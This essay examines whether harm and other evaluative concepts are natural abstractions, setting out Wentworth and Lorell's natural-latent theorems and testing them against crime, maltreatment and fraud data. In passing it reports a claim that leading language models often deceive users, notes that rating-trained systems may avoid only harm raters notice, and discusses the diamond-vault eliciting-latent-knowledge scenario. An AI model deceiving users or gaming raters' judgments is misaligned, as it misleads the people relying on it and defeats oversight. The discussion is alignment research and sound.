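# Whether harm and other evaluative concepts can be natural abstractions

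## What it would mean for harm to be a natural abstraction

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the conjecture that very different minds will come to use roughly the same compact summaries of parts of the world, such as "tree" or "temperature", because of how the physical world is structured. These shared summaries are called natural abstractions. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people want), has developed the hypothesis since about 2020, mostly with physical things like gases, gears and trees in mind.

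Harm is a harder case. An AI system that should avoid harm needs some idea of what it is. If harm is a natural abstraction, one could expect a learner quite unlike a human to pick up the concept from the world, much as it picks up "tree". If the concept is instead peculiar to humans, the learner may acquire one that matches it in ordinary cases but differs in unusual ones.

### What the word "tree" keeps

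Wentworth's main example in *Alignment By Default* (2020) is a tree. The tree has a vast number of molecules in exact positions and a unique bark pattern, but almost none of this detail is useful for predicting anything far away. The molecules do affect distant things by moving the air, but the air's own random motion hides those effects. Similarly, a butterfly's wingbeat may alter a hurricane's path, but knowing about it doesn't help forecast the hurricane without knowing what all the other butterflies are doing.

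Some information does get through the noise: that a tree stands there, how big it is, what kind it is, and what it has in common with other trees. The concept "tree" keeps this and drops the rest. For Wentworth, a concept is a natural abstraction if it summarises all the information relevant to anything far away, and if the summary does not depend much on what "far away" means. Something is far away if an influence has to pass through many intervening things to reach it, whether or not it is far away in metres.

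An abstraction can greatly reduce the information needed to describe an object. Wentworth gave the example of a water bottle in May 2022 on episode 15 of AXRP, a podcast on AI alignment research. Six numbers fix the bottle's position and orientation, and a few more describe the lid, although the bottle contains roughly a mole of particles (about 6 × 10²³). A mind with limited memory cannot keep track of every particle, so it does better to store the six numbers. The choice of what to discard matters, however. *Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques* (2023), a review of Wentworth's programme, points out that an engineer can ignore the exact voltages in a chip and treat it as an ideal logical circuit, whereas someone who discards details at random will probably lose a crucial piece.

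*Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) splits the hypothesis into three claims. The first, "abstractability", is that for most physical systems, the information that matters far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system. The second, "human-compatibility", is that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. The third, "convergence", is that a wide variety of learners arrive at approximately the same summaries. A concept can be part of everyday English without meeting the other two conditions, and Wentworth concedes on the AXRP podcast that people may sometimes have missed the natural boundaries.

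Wentworth also argues from how quickly children learn words. If a picture consists of a million bits, there are 2^1,000,000 possible pictures, and 2 to the power of that number of ways to sort them into apples and non-apples. A learner with no prior leaning would need about 2^1,000,000 labelled pictures to find the right way, but babies need only one or two. Something must have narrowed the possibilities beforehand, and he proposes natural abstractions. The argument leaves open how much of the narrowing is due to the world and how much to the child's inherited brain. That might matter a good deal for harm, though it hardly matters for apples, because artificial networks with no such inheritance learn to recognize apples too.

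Harm can be a natural abstraction even if its boundary is fuzzy. Wentworth places whales near the border of both fish and mammals because they share many features with each, and a cluster can have a well-defined centre without a sharp boundary. He would worry about a word that people all use but understand differently, so that they constantly talk past each other. Widespread misunderstanding of this kind about the central cases of harm would therefore be much stronger evidence against a natural abstraction than the existence of borderline cases, such as a fair business rival or a blunt but accurate review.

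### Why harm looks different

Applying an evaluative concept, such as harm, cruelty or fairness, means judging that something is good or bad, for someone or in general. Suppose an insurance assessor concludes that a flood harmed a farmer. The assessor is the observer, the human or artificial mind that forms the concept and applies it. The farmer is the affected party, the person, animal or other being that is harmed. The assessor's conclusion depends on the farmer's interests, meaning whatever makes things go better or worse for the farmer, whichever theory of well-being one holds.

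An observer can identify an oak without asking what is good for whom, but identifying harm requires looking at who is affected and what they have at stake. A flood that ruins a farmer can be good for ducks, so even a complete description of the water, the soil and the drowned seedlings does not settle whether the flood was harmful.

An observer can learn a lot about other oaks from one oak, because oaks share descent and construction. But harms such as a broken leg, a leaked secret and an unpaid wage have no material or shape in common. Each may have many effects, such as a limp, a resignation or a lawsuit, but it is far from obvious that one compact summary lies behind them all.

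### Wentworth's argument about human values, and his correction

*Alignment By Default* is about human values as a whole rather than harm in particular. Its argument begins with an imaginary computer simulation that tracks every molecule in a group of people. The simulation could predict anything those people do, so in one sense it contains everything about their values. But a user would need a recipe for finding the values among the molecules, which Wentworth calls an embedding. A molecular simulation of a forest would likewise need an embedding to locate the trees. By contrast, in real neural networks that had learned only to predict their data, a single neuron, or a single direction in the activity of a few neurons, responded to trees. Wentworth's explanation is that such networks cannot pass around every detail, so they pass around natural abstractions.

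Wentworth argues that human values could be a natural abstraction even if they are an accidental jumble of rules of thumb left by evolution. A tree is also a jumble, a pile of "organic spaghetti code", yet "tree" is a natural abstraction. He concedes that a tree is an object, whereas values are a property of an object, a human being. He proposes that humans have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns. The summary "human" contains a lot of information that can be divided into components, and values are one of those components. On this basis he gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems built for prediction would end up with a simple embedding of human values. His largest source of doubt was how to think about properties of natural abstractions, which the analogy with branching patterns depends on.

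The analogy fits harm less well than it fits values. Someone who knew everything about the farmer would know the farmer's interests, and might fairly compare them to a branching pattern. But harm is a relation between those interests and an event, so examining the farmer alone will not reveal it.

Wentworth later withdrew part of the claim, or at least part of what readers had taken him to claim. *Niceness is unnatural* (October 2022), an essay by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that human kindness depends on accidents of human history and brain design. In the comments, Wentworth wrote that he claims only that the *inputs* to human values, the things people care about, are natural abstractions (his examples on AXRP were his pants, windows and trees, as opposed to fluctuations in quantum fields). He said he was agnostic about whether human values are themselves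 a natural abstraction, and admitted that *Alignment By Default* had explained the distinction badly. He thought niceness and cooperation were likelier candidates than "human values", though without much confidence, and agreed with Soares that they might be specific to environments made up mainly of human minds. He considers it an empirical question which value-loaded concepts are natural abstractions, and in which environments. In another comment, he raised his estimate that the inputs are natural abstractions to at least 85%, and gave the differences in values between distant cultures as his main reason for doubting that values are.

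The correction makes harm hard to classify. Harm looks like an input, because people care about whether they and others come to harm as something that happens in the world. But the concept already contains an evaluation. "Broken leg" and "burnt house" are inputs in the plain sense, and an observer can recognise both without any view about what is good for anyone. "Harm" groups them together because both are bad for somebody. Confidence that "broken leg" and "burnt house" are natural abstractions therefore does not automatically extend to "harm".

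### Any mind, or any mind that models humans

A reply to Wentworth in the same thread used shapes to distinguish two things people might mean when they call human values a natural abstraction. Most civilisations would have the concept of a sphere. Hardly any aliens would come up with the exact shape of a human body on their own, but any who dealt with humans would soon develop a mental shorthand for it.

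The *universal reading* is that any capable mind in a world like this one would form the concept of harm, even if it never encountered a human. The *modelling reading* is that any mind that models humans would form the concept, because it could not otherwise make much sense of apologies, seat belts or revenge. The commenter judged the universal reading false for human values and the modelling reading probably true in the ways that matter, but added that human minds are messy, so there may be several valid answers to what a given person values.

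Animals can be harmed too, so the concept of harm, unlike that of "human values", might not depend on there being people. A mind on a planet with animals but no people could benefit from a concept of things going badly for a creature, if only to predict which creatures will flee, sicken or die. It is hard to say in advance whether that would be the human concept of harm or a related one closer to "damage".

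The distinction affects what counts as evidence. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so a model's agreement with its users about what is harmful fits the modelling reading but lends very little support to the universal one. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (May 2026) compares shared concepts to the similar bodies of sharks and dolphins, which evolved because both had to move fast through water. Learners may likewise share a concept because they had similar data and were under similar pressures. Such a concept is a convergent abstraction, whether or not it reflects a natural division in the world. The essay suggests that aliens from the same physical universe would probably develop concepts of arithmetic and solid objects, and would also acquire concepts of money, smiles and promises if they studied the Earth. Harm could easily belong to this second group.

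Concepts that merely converge can also diverge in extreme or adversarial cases. Standard image classifiers agree with people about photographs of apples, but an alteration that people barely notice can make a classifier label an apple as a toaster with high confidence. The essay raises the concern that human and machine concepts of goodness may similarly agree on most ordinary cases but no longer agree reliably once an AI system optimises hard for its own version.

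### Having the concept without caring

An agent can have a concept without being moved by it. A torturer, for example, needs the concept of harm as much as a doctor does. Arguments about natural abstractions bear directly only on whether an agent forms a concept. One commenter on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* observed that people have the concepts of egoism and altruism even though they are neither wholly selfish nor wholly selfless.

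Much of Soares's case in *Niceness is unnatural* therefore does not count against harm being a natural abstraction. He argues that kindness helped human ancestors form alliances, and that other minds could get the same benefit by different means, such as a record of honesty or a way of thinking that partners can inspect. He also suspects that people feel for others because the brain models other people with the machinery it uses to model itself, and an AI system need not work this way. These are reasons to doubt that an AI system would be kind, but a system with no empathy could still predict very accurately what hurts people.

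*Convergence of abstractions* describes the missing step as an engineering task. Once a system's model of the world represents human values well enough, designers still have to build something that points to that representation as the target. In 2020, Wentworth put the chance that further training would produce an aligned system at only 10–20%, given a simple embedding of human values. Multiplying this by his 70% chance of such an embedding gives 7–14%, in line with the roughly 10% he gave the whole path. The step is hard because training data are always a stand-in for what people want. A system that learns from human ratings may learn to avoid whatever raters mark as harmful, but not the harm they fail to notice.

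The same gap appears in *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* (2026), an exchange between the researcher known as davidad and Gabriel Alfour. Davidad believes that, somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, leading language models came to grasp a natural abstraction of what it is to be good. He grants that they still often deceive their users, and compares them to a calculus student who understands differentiation but makes mistakes in the exam. Alfour denies that anyone, human or machine, has discovered such an abstraction. He argues that if morality were like integration, it would by now have a canonical definition and whole classes of solved problems. He also finds that the models give contradictory answers depending on how one asks. Unreliable behaviour is weak evidence against davidad's view, because a system can have a concept and fail to act on it. Contradictory judgements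 are better evidence, because they bear on whether the system has the concept at all.

"Good" also covers much more than "harm", so harm might be a natural abstraction even if goodness is not. For example, the two men's disagreement about early abortion is partly about how much an embryo counts, and people can disagree about that while agreeing entirely about what would harm a grown woman.

Whether harm is a natural abstraction depends on two questions. The first is whether it meets the conditions of Wentworth's later mathematics, which applies to a concept only if information about the thing recurs in many places and the concept captures what those places have in common. The second is whether the dependence of a verdict of harm on the affected party's interests rules the concept out, or whether those interests are just more facts about the world that an observer can learn.

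## The two conditions a natural abstraction must meet

Wentworth describes an abstraction as the information that survives at a distance, but this doesn't specify how much a summary must keep or how to check whether it does. In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and David Lorell replace this description with two exact conditions. Two minds can predict the same events equally well while using quite different concepts internally, so matching predictions don't prove matching concepts, a difficulty usually associated with the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. Wentworth and Lorell treat this as a problem of translation and ask when one mind can still be certain that another has the information carried by the first mind's concept.

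### Uncertainty in bits

Both conditions concern uncertainty, which information theory measures in bits. The entropy of a variable, written H, is the average uncertainty about it. A fair coin has one bit of entropy, a coin that lands heads 99% of the time has about 0.08, and a two-headed coin has none. The conditional entropy H(L | X) is the average uncertainty about L that remains after seeing X. If it is zero, X determines L.

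Two variables are independent when learning one doesn't help in guessing the other. They are *conditionally* independent given a third variable when this is true for anyone who already knows the third. For example, shoe size and reading ability are correlated among schoolchildren because both increase with age, but the correlation largely disappears among children of exactly the same age.

### Mediation and redundancy

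Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, have each learned a model of the same two observables, X₁ and X₂. An observable is a part of the world that a model predicts, treated as a random variable, such as the view from one camera or the state of one region of a gas. Both models give the same probability to every combination of values of X₁ and X₂. But the models may differ in their latent variables, the unobserved quantities each agent uses to explain why X₁ and X₂ are related. Call one such variable L.

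L meets the *mediation condition* if X₁ and X₂ are independent given L:

P(X₁, X₂ | L) = P(X₁ | L) × P(X₂ | L)

L then accounts for everything the observables have in common. The standard example is a die of unknown bias. Someone who doesn't know the bias has reason to expect more sixes after a run of them. Someone who knows it learns nothing about the next roll from earlier ones, so the bias mediates between the rolls.

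L meets the *redundancy condition* if each observable, taken alone, is enough to work L out. The approximate version allows a small error ε:

H(L | X₁) ≤ ε and H(L | X₂) ≤ ε

The colour of a bicycle in a photograph is redundant in this sense, because any small patch of the bicycle shows it.

A latent variable that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. Wentworth and Lorell's main example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Temperature is redundant because someone can estimate it very precisely from any one chunk of the gas that is much smaller than the container but still holds a great many molecules. It also mediates because the molecules move chaotically, so someone who already knows the temperature learns practically nothing about the exact state of one chunk from the exact state of another some distance away.

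Either condition is easy to meet alone. A constant is perfectly redundant, since it is known without looking at X₁ or X₂, but it explains none of the dependence between them. The complete record of X₁ is a perfect mediator, because someone who has read it has nothing left to learn about X₁ from X₂, but it can rarely be worked out from X₂ alone. Redundancy is easier to meet when a variable contains less information, and mediation when it contains more, so one variable can meet both only if the world has some special structure.

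Whether a latent meets the redundancy condition depends on how finely one divides the observables. A single roll gives very little information about a die's bias, so the bias fails the condition when each roll is a separate observable. It does meet a weaker version, which requires only that one can work out L from all the observables but one, since any 999 rolls out of 1,000 give nearly the same estimate. Wentworth and Lorell get a better result by treating the first 500 rolls as one observable and the last 500 as the other. *Approximately deterministic natural latents* does the same with two batches of 1,000 rolls. To a reasonable precision, the bias is then both the smallest summary of everything in one batch that is relevant to the other and the largest piece of information that one can calculate from either batch alone. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* (2024) points out that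 redundancy over two or three such groups is enough to show that two agents' latents match.

### Theorem 1: a mediator determines whatever is redundant

If L mediates between X₁ and X₂, and another variable R is redundant over them, then L determines R (Theorem 1). Anyone who knows L can work out R without seeing X₁ or X₂.

The proof for the exact case starts from the fact that R can be calculated from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone, with the same result. Among cases with the same value of L, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the two results are independent too. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if both are constant. R is therefore constant whenever L is fixed, which is what it means for L to determine R.

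In the approximate case, if the mediation error is εₘ and each redundancy error is at most εᵣ, someone who knows L has at most εₘ + 2εᵣ bits of uncertainty about R. (The mediation error is the information, in bits, that X₁ and X₂ still give about each other once L is known.)

Wentworth and Lorell work this out for a coin of unknown bias. Carol initially considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times and notes the median, which amounts to whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same for another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, so εₘ is zero. The median is approximately redundant, because the batches have different medians less than 2% of the time. On average, someone who has seen only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first, compared with one bit for someone who has seen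 neither.

A rough calculation gives almost the same figure. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is seriously in doubt only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. This has about a 6% chance of happening, and when it does, the uncertainty is roughly one bit, so the average uncertainty is about 0.06 bits.

By Theorem 1, someone who knows the bias then has at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12, bits of uncertainty about the first median. The paper leaves lowering this bound to 0.058 as an exercise. One way is to use the fact that the bias mediates, so someone who knows it learns nothing more about the first median from the second batch. Their uncertainty is therefore the same as if they had seen the second batch too, which is at most the 0.058 bits they would have after seeing the second batch alone.

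The median is redundant, but it isn't a natural latent, because it leaves most of the connection between the batches unexplained. By the usual large-sample approximation, the two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and the median accounts for less than one bit. Someone who knows only that heads were in the majority can't tell a bias of 0.55 from one of 0.95, so they could still learn a lot about the second batch from the exact count in the first.

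### Theorem 2: which concepts are sure to translate

Alice has a latent that mediates between X₁ and X₂. She wants a guarantee that any latent Bob uses that also mediates between them will determine hers. She has this guarantee if and only if her latent is natural (Theorem 2).

Half of the proof follows from Theorem 1. If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, so every mediator determines it, including Bob's. For the other half, suppose that Alice has the guarantee. X₁ always mediates, so Bob could use it as his latent, which means X₁ must determine Alice's latent. The same argument applies to X₂, so her latent is redundant. It also mediates by assumption, so it is natural. If Alice and Bob both use natural latents, each latent determines the other, so the two contain the same information.

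The guarantee holds even if Bob memorises one entire observable and forms no concepts in the ordinary sense. A concept that fails the redundancy condition has no mathematical guarantee, but it may still turn up in most real minds, because they have limited memory and similar needs.

Alice's latent only has to be redundant to be recoverable from Bob's. Any redundant variable can be recovered from every mediating latent, even if, like the coin's median, it doesn't mediate. If a redundant variable also mediates, it is a natural latent, and by Theorem 1 it determines every other redundant variable. It is therefore the most informative variable that every mediating latent must contain. A concept that is redundant but doesn't mediate could be safe to translate and still leave out most of what the observables have in common. This possibility matters for the concept of harm.

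A commenter on *Natural Latents* suggests that if an AI system's latent mediates between some future observables, and a human's latent is redundant over them, people could in principle work out the variable they care about from the system's latent without seeing the observables. The commenter adds that people often care about things that typical sensors do not come close to determining.

### When natural latents exist

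An exact natural latent exists only if a deterministic constraint links the observables X₁ and X₂, so that some quantity calculated from X₁ always equals some quantity calculated from X₂, and the observables are independent given the value of that quantity. Suppose a printer picks red or blue at random and prints two cards in that colour, each with its own random number. The colour is an exact natural latent because either card reveals it and, once it is known, neither card gives any information about the other's number.

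Now suppose the printer uses the wrong colour for the second card 1% of the time. Every combination of colours is then possible, so only constants are certain to come out the same whichever card they are calculated from. Constants are therefore the only exact redundant variables, and they don't explain the correlation between the cards, so no exact natural latent remains, even though the cards still match 99% of the time. The colour of the first card is still an approximate natural latent, because it mediates exactly and the second card leaves only 0.08 bits of uncertainty about it.

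*Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) makes the same point with two cameras in opposite corners of a room. The room's contents are the intended natural latent, but 1% noise is enough to destroy the exact version. The paper calls exact natural latents "measure-zero objects", meaning that a distribution picked at random has essentially no chance of containing one. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) connects this to older information theory. Péter Gács and János Körner measured what two variables share by the largest variable that can be calculated from either one alone. Aaron Wyner measured it by the least information that a mediator can contain. An exact natural latent exists only when the two measures are equal, which they usually aren't.

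We should therefore judge almost any real concept by how large its errors are compared with the information it carries. Reducing one error often increases the other. If Carol rounds the coin's bias coarsely, either batch is usually enough to determine the rounded value, but the batches still share information that the rounding has discarded. Finer rounding captures more of that shared information but makes a single batch less likely to determine the value.

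A natural latent is also a single variable common to all the observables, but much information is shared by only some of them. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation allows a separate latent variable for each subset of the observables. *A summary of Condensation* (2026) illustrates this with 36 points in four clusters, which themselves form two groups. Each cluster has a variable for its centre, each group has a variable for its centre, and one more variable gives the shape common to all the clusters. If two agents' models both score perfectly on Eisenstat's measure, each variable in one model, together with the more widely shared variables above it, contains the same information as its counterpart in the other. The agreement between natural latents is the special case in which one variable covers all the observables.

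### Corrections to the approximate theory

In earlier work, Wentworth and Lorell used a looser definition that allowed a latent to contain randomness of its own. For a *stochastic* natural latent, it is enough that someone who has seen either observable learns nothing more about L from the other. The temperature of a gas combined with an irrelevant coin toss would qualify, although no measurement of the gas could reveal the toss. In their preface to *Natural Latents*, they write that the looser definition put an "ugly and confusing caveat" on everything in an earlier paper. The 2025 paper uses the stricter, *deterministic* definition, in which each observable must determine L.

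They had also conjectured that wherever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, there is a deterministic one that is nearly as good. In August 2025, they published a proof in which the errors grew by a factor of about nine. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood then found a mistake in the step about redrawing a latent at random from a single observable. In October, Lorell (2025) proved a version of this step in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, with no error exceeding five times the sum of the original ones. But this version used a different measure of error from the rest of the theory, so it did not fix the original proof.

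Lorell (2026) proved the conjecture in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*. He worked with language models for about a month to write the proof in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check step by step. The proof shows that the total error of the best deterministic latent is at most a constant times the total error of any stochastic one. Lorell's constant was 1,771. Commenters reduced it to 698 and later to 96, and one of them proved a similar bound for any number of observables. The constant can't be lower than 1.948, and numerical tests suggest that the true value is about 2.

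The size of the constant matters in practice. If a stochastic latent has a total error of 0.01 bits, a constant of 96 guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of at most 0.96 bits. That guarantee is almost worthless for a yes-or-no concept, which contains at most one bit. With a constant of 2, the bound would be 0.02 bits. Theorems 1 and 2 are unaffected because they do not use the faulty step.

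### The older theorems and the 2023 critique

Before natural latents, Wentworth worked with summary statistics, quantities such as an average that keep everything in the data relevant to some question. His *telephone theorem* is named after the game in which players whisper a message down a line. In the theorem, information about a starting point passes through a chain of stages, each of which depends only on the one before. A stage can lose information but can't recover what earlier stages lost, so the amount never rises. Since it can't fall below zero, it must level off. In the limit, the only information left is what each stage passes intact to the next. The theorem is a mathematical version of the idea that only a few facts about a tree matter far away.

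Another result generalised a theorem that Koopman, Pitman and Darmois proved independently in the 1930s. The original theorem shows that if a few numbers can summarise a sample however large it is, as the mean and the spread do for a bell curve, the sample must come from a mathematically convenient class of distributions called the exponential family. Wentworth extended the theorem to large systems in which each variable interacts directly with only a few others. If such a system has a short summary, most of the system must have the exponential-family form. He hoped to prove that natural abstractions always lead to distributions of this kind, but his proof failed. He told the researchers who reviewed his programme in 2023 that he thought the claim itself was 80% likely to be false.

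The reviewers made several criticisms of the theory as it then stood in that review. They objected that the telephone theorem does not show that the surviving summary is small, since a chain that preserves every detail also satisfies the theorem. Wentworth had said it was more or less proved that small summaries exist, and he conceded in reply that he had been a bit overexcited. The reviewers also objected that the theorems were about infinite distances. The speed of a turning gear matters to someone a few feet away but not to anyone in another galaxy, so the useful abstractions must be found at finite distances. Wentworth agreed, and later said that the finite case was harder than he had expected.

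Another objection was that information theory ignores how a mind stores information. A well-encrypted letter contains all the information in the original, but it's useless to someone who can't decrypt it. Wentworth also agreed with this, but he disagreed with the reviewers about the choice of variables. They imagined two particles always on the same side of a line, so that the position of either reveals which side both are on. If the same particles are described by their centre of mass and the distance between them, there may be no redundancy at all. Wentworth replied that physical influences are local, which strongly favours treating separate places as separate variables. The reviewers were not convinced, because physicists routinely use centres of mass.

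The 2025 paper answers some of these objections by dealing with finite sets of observables, giving explicit error bounds and including full proofs. The objection about storage still applies, because "determines" in Theorems 1 and 2 means only that the information is present. Bob's latent might determine Alice's only as an encrypted letter determines the original, in which case both would find translation hard. The reviewers also complained that there were few experiments, and a theorem about ideal agents can't make up for that.

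### What the theorems assume

The observables in Theorems 1 and 2 can be medical records or complaints as well as physical objects such as chunks of gas. But Alice and Bob must share some observables and divide them into X₁ and X₂ in the same way. Both latents must also explain the whole connection between X₁ and X₂. If Bob's latent explains only part of it, the rest may include what Alice's concept is about. The approximate version allows a small gap of this kind because the bound includes the mediation error.

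Alice and Bob must also make the same predictions about these observables, though they can disagree about everything else. This assumption is more fragile. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) describes a channel that carries messages of a million random bits. Alice is almost certain that the output is a copy of the input, while Bob is almost certain that it is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in a million billion. By the theory's usual measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, their predictions are only about 50 bits apart, which is small compared with the million bits in a message. Yet the entire message is a natural latent for Alice, while for Bob a variable that carries no information is one, each with errors of about a billionth of a bit.

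The example rules out a general theorem that agents whose predictions are close by this measure must have similar natural latents. It is less clear whether this is a serious problem in practice. Alice and Bob disagree about whether the channel works at all, so we would expect them to describe it differently. One commenter doubted that people and language models, or models trained on slightly different data, differ in this way. An addition to the post shows that one way of constructing latents keeps them close when the predictions are close, but the bound gets worse as the number of observables grows. In a 2025 discussion of *Natural Latents*, someone acknowledged in a reply that the agreement condition still had no robust approximate version, though there were some ways around the problem.

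## Whether information about harm is repeated across the world

The redundancy condition requires that someone could work out from any one observable whether harm occurred. An ordinary assault looks like a promising case. Suppose a stranger punches a man in a bar and breaks his cheekbone. An X-ray shows the fracture. For weeks the man sleeps badly, misses work and avoids the street the bar is on. Two people at the next table remember the blow. A nurse writes down what the man tells her, a police officer takes a statement, and months later a court convicts the stranger. Each of these is a trace of the harm, an observable that carries information about whether it occurred.

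No single trace is conclusive. A fall can also break a cheekbone, people miss work because of flu, witnesses mistake horseplay for a fight, and courts acquit guilty people. The condition allows a small error, so it matters how large the error is and whether more traces would reduce it.

### A calculation with unreliable traces

The numbers in this example are an illustration, not measurements. Suppose that harm occurred in half of a large set of cases, so that "did harm occur?" is a fair yes-or-no variable with one bit of entropy. Each trace points the wrong way 5% of the time, and the errors are independent. Someone who sees one trace is then left with

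−0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.286 bits

of uncertainty. That is more than a quarter of what they started with, so a single trace meets the redundancy condition rather badly.

As with the rolls of a die, several observables together leave much less uncertainty than one. Three traces all agree in about 86% of cases, and when they do, the chance that all three are wrong is roughly 1 in 7,000. In the other 14%, one trace disagrees with the other two and cancels one of them, which leaves the same uncertainty as a single trace, 0.286 bits. The average uncertainty is therefore about 0.14 × 0.286 bits, plus a tiny amount for the unanimous cases, or 0.043 bits in total.

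If six traces are split into two batches of three, harm mediates exactly between the batches: their errors are independent, so the batches are independent once harm is known. By Wentworth and Lorell's Theorem 1, any other variable that fully mediates between the batches leaves at most 2 × 0.043, or about 0.09, bits of uncertainty about harm. A mind that explained everything the two batches had in common would therefore have at least 0.91 of the one bit of information about harm, whatever concepts it used.

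This result depends heavily on the assumption that the traces are independent. The nurse's note, the police statement and the verdict may all go back to what the victim said. If all three copy one account, and that account is wrong 5% of the time, they leave 0.286 bits of uncertainty, the same as one trace would. Real traces fall between fully independent and fully copied, since a court hears witnesses as well as the victim.

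Rare harms can also make the condition look easier to meet than it is. If only 1% of cases involve harm, someone who always answers "no harm" without looking at any trace has just 0.08 bits of uncertainty, so an error of that size doesn't show that the traces carry information about harm.

### Harms that leave no trace

Suppose next that a fifth of harms are concealed so well that every observable looks as it would if nothing had happened. Even with unlimited traces, an observer can identify only the other four-fifths, which make up 40% of all cases. Among the remaining 60%, one case in six is a concealed harm. A one-in-six chance has an entropy of 0.65 bits, so the average uncertainty about harm across all cases is 60% of that, or 0.39 bits. Theorem 1 then guarantees only that a mediator leaves at most 0.78 bits of uncertainty about harm, which is a weak bound because harm has only one bit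 of entropy in total.

The traces still share information about whether there was a harm that others could detect (*recognised harm*). A batch of three traces leaves about 0.042 bits of uncertainty about recognised harm, and an unlimited batch leaves none. Recognised harm also mediates exactly between the batches. It is therefore the natural latent in this example, and harm is not, although the two variables have the same value in 90% of cases.

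Wentworth discusses a close parallel in *What Does the Natural Abstraction Framework Say About ELK* (2022). Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of finding out what information a predictive model has about things its users cannot see. In the standard example, a camera watches a diamond in a vault and a model predicts the video. A thief could take the diamond and put a screen showing a picture of it in front of the camera. Wentworth argues that the real diamond and its picture are different natural abstractions unless the picture is perfect. For instance, a scratch visible in the early frames would not help the model predict the frames after the swap.

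He also warns that an efficient model might never calculate what is happening behind the screen, because it only has to predict the video. A model that only had to predict hospital and court records would likewise gain little from tracking assaults that never reach either. If the model has learned how the world behaves, its users might still be able to derive what it didn't calculate. For example, a model that has learned how blows affect bodies and how threats affect witnesses could be used to infer an assault that nobody reported.

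### How well real traces agree

The one-fifth in the example is arbitrary, and for some harms it is far too low. In the United States in 2024, the police heard about 73% of robberies, 69% of aggravated assaults, 40% of simple assaults and 24% of rapes and other sexual assaults, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Key Findings from the 2024 NCVS* (2025), which uses a survey that asks people about crimes against them. If police reports are never false and harm again occurred in half of the cases, someone who knows only whether there is a report would have 0.47 bits of uncertainty about whether a robbery occurred, 0.76 for a simple assault and 0.87 for a rape or sexual assault. The survey also misses crimes that people won't tell an interviewer about.

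The two sources also show different trends. In the survey, violent crime rose from 2015 to 2018, fell until 2021 and rose again in 2022, whereas News From The States describes the rates in police data as relatively stable over the decade.

Child maltreatment allows a more direct test, because researchers have compared two sources of information about it for the same people. *Measuring childhood maltreatment to predict early-adult psychopathology* (Newbury, Arseneault and colleagues, 2018) used data from a study that followed British twins from the age of 5. Researchers visited the families when the children were 5, 7, 10 and 12, interviewed the mother or other main caregiver, looked for signs of neglect and compiled a file on each child. At 18, the twins answered a questionnaire about their lives before the age of 12.

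Of 2,055 participants, 152 had a file that indicated severe maltreatment and 180 reported moderate or severe maltreatment themselves. Only 42 people were in both groups. Whether a participant's file indicated severe maltreatment has an entropy of 0.381 bits, and knowing whether they reported maltreatment themselves reduces this to 0.363. Self-reports therefore remove about 5% of the uncertainty about the files, whereas perfectly redundant reports would remove all of it.

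Part of the mismatch is due to the different thresholds, and neither trace is a perfect record of what happened. But the result is typical. *Agreement Between Prospective and Retrospective Measures of Childhood Maltreatment* (Baldwin, Reuben and colleagues, 2019) combined 16 studies with 25,471 participants. Average agreement was 0.19, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Of the people whom others had observed to be maltreated as children, 52% did not report it later. Of all the people who later reported maltreatment, 56% had no matching observation from childhood.

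Later mental illness is another possible trace, and it correlates mainly with the person's own report. Francis, Tsaligopoulou and colleagues (2023), in *Subjective and objective experiences of childhood adversity*, found that self-reported maltreatment was correlated with mental illness (r = 0.16) after they allowed for official records and other objective measures. After allowing for self-reports, they found almost no correlation between the objective measures and mental illness (r = 0.06, with a margin of error that includes zero). Francis and colleagues suggest that the harm to mental health comes mostly from the person's subjective experience. Depressed people may also remember their childhoods as worse than they were, although Newbury and colleagues consider the evidence for this inconclusive. On either explanation, the official record and the illness share very little information that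 could serve as a natural latent.

These results are close to a worst case, because the victims are young and the person who harmed them may be the one answering the researchers' questions. Some mothers in the twin study described severe abuse only after several visits, when they had come to trust the interviewers. Information about a cheekbone broken in a crowded bar would be repeated much more widely.

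### Fraud, slow poisoning and victims who cannot complain

An undetected harm may still have left many traces. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed, its clients had to find new auditors, and regulators, investors and journalists examined these companies unusually closely. They found three times as much fraud as in comparable companies, Alexander Dyck says in the University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds*. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) infer from this in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. They treat the other two-thirds or so as a lower bound on the share that stays hidden, since even the closer scrutiny may have missed some. The inference assumes that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies.

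The evidence of these frauds was in ledgers and bank transfers all along. The redundancy condition doesn't depend on whether anyone has looked, so information about a fraud may be redundant across the company's internal accounts but not across its published reports. Anyone who claims that harm meets the condition has to specify which observables they mean. A mind that sees only published reports will not acquire the same concept as one that sees the ledgers.

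Each trace of slow poisoning is ambiguous. If a village well contained a little arsenic, the villagers might be tired and have stomach trouble, but so do many people who drink clean water. A comparison with neighbouring villages could show beyond doubt that the well makes people ill, but not whether it had made any particular villager ill. The information that the well harms people could therefore be redundant over large groups of villagers, even though the information that it harmed a particular villager is not redundant over anything.

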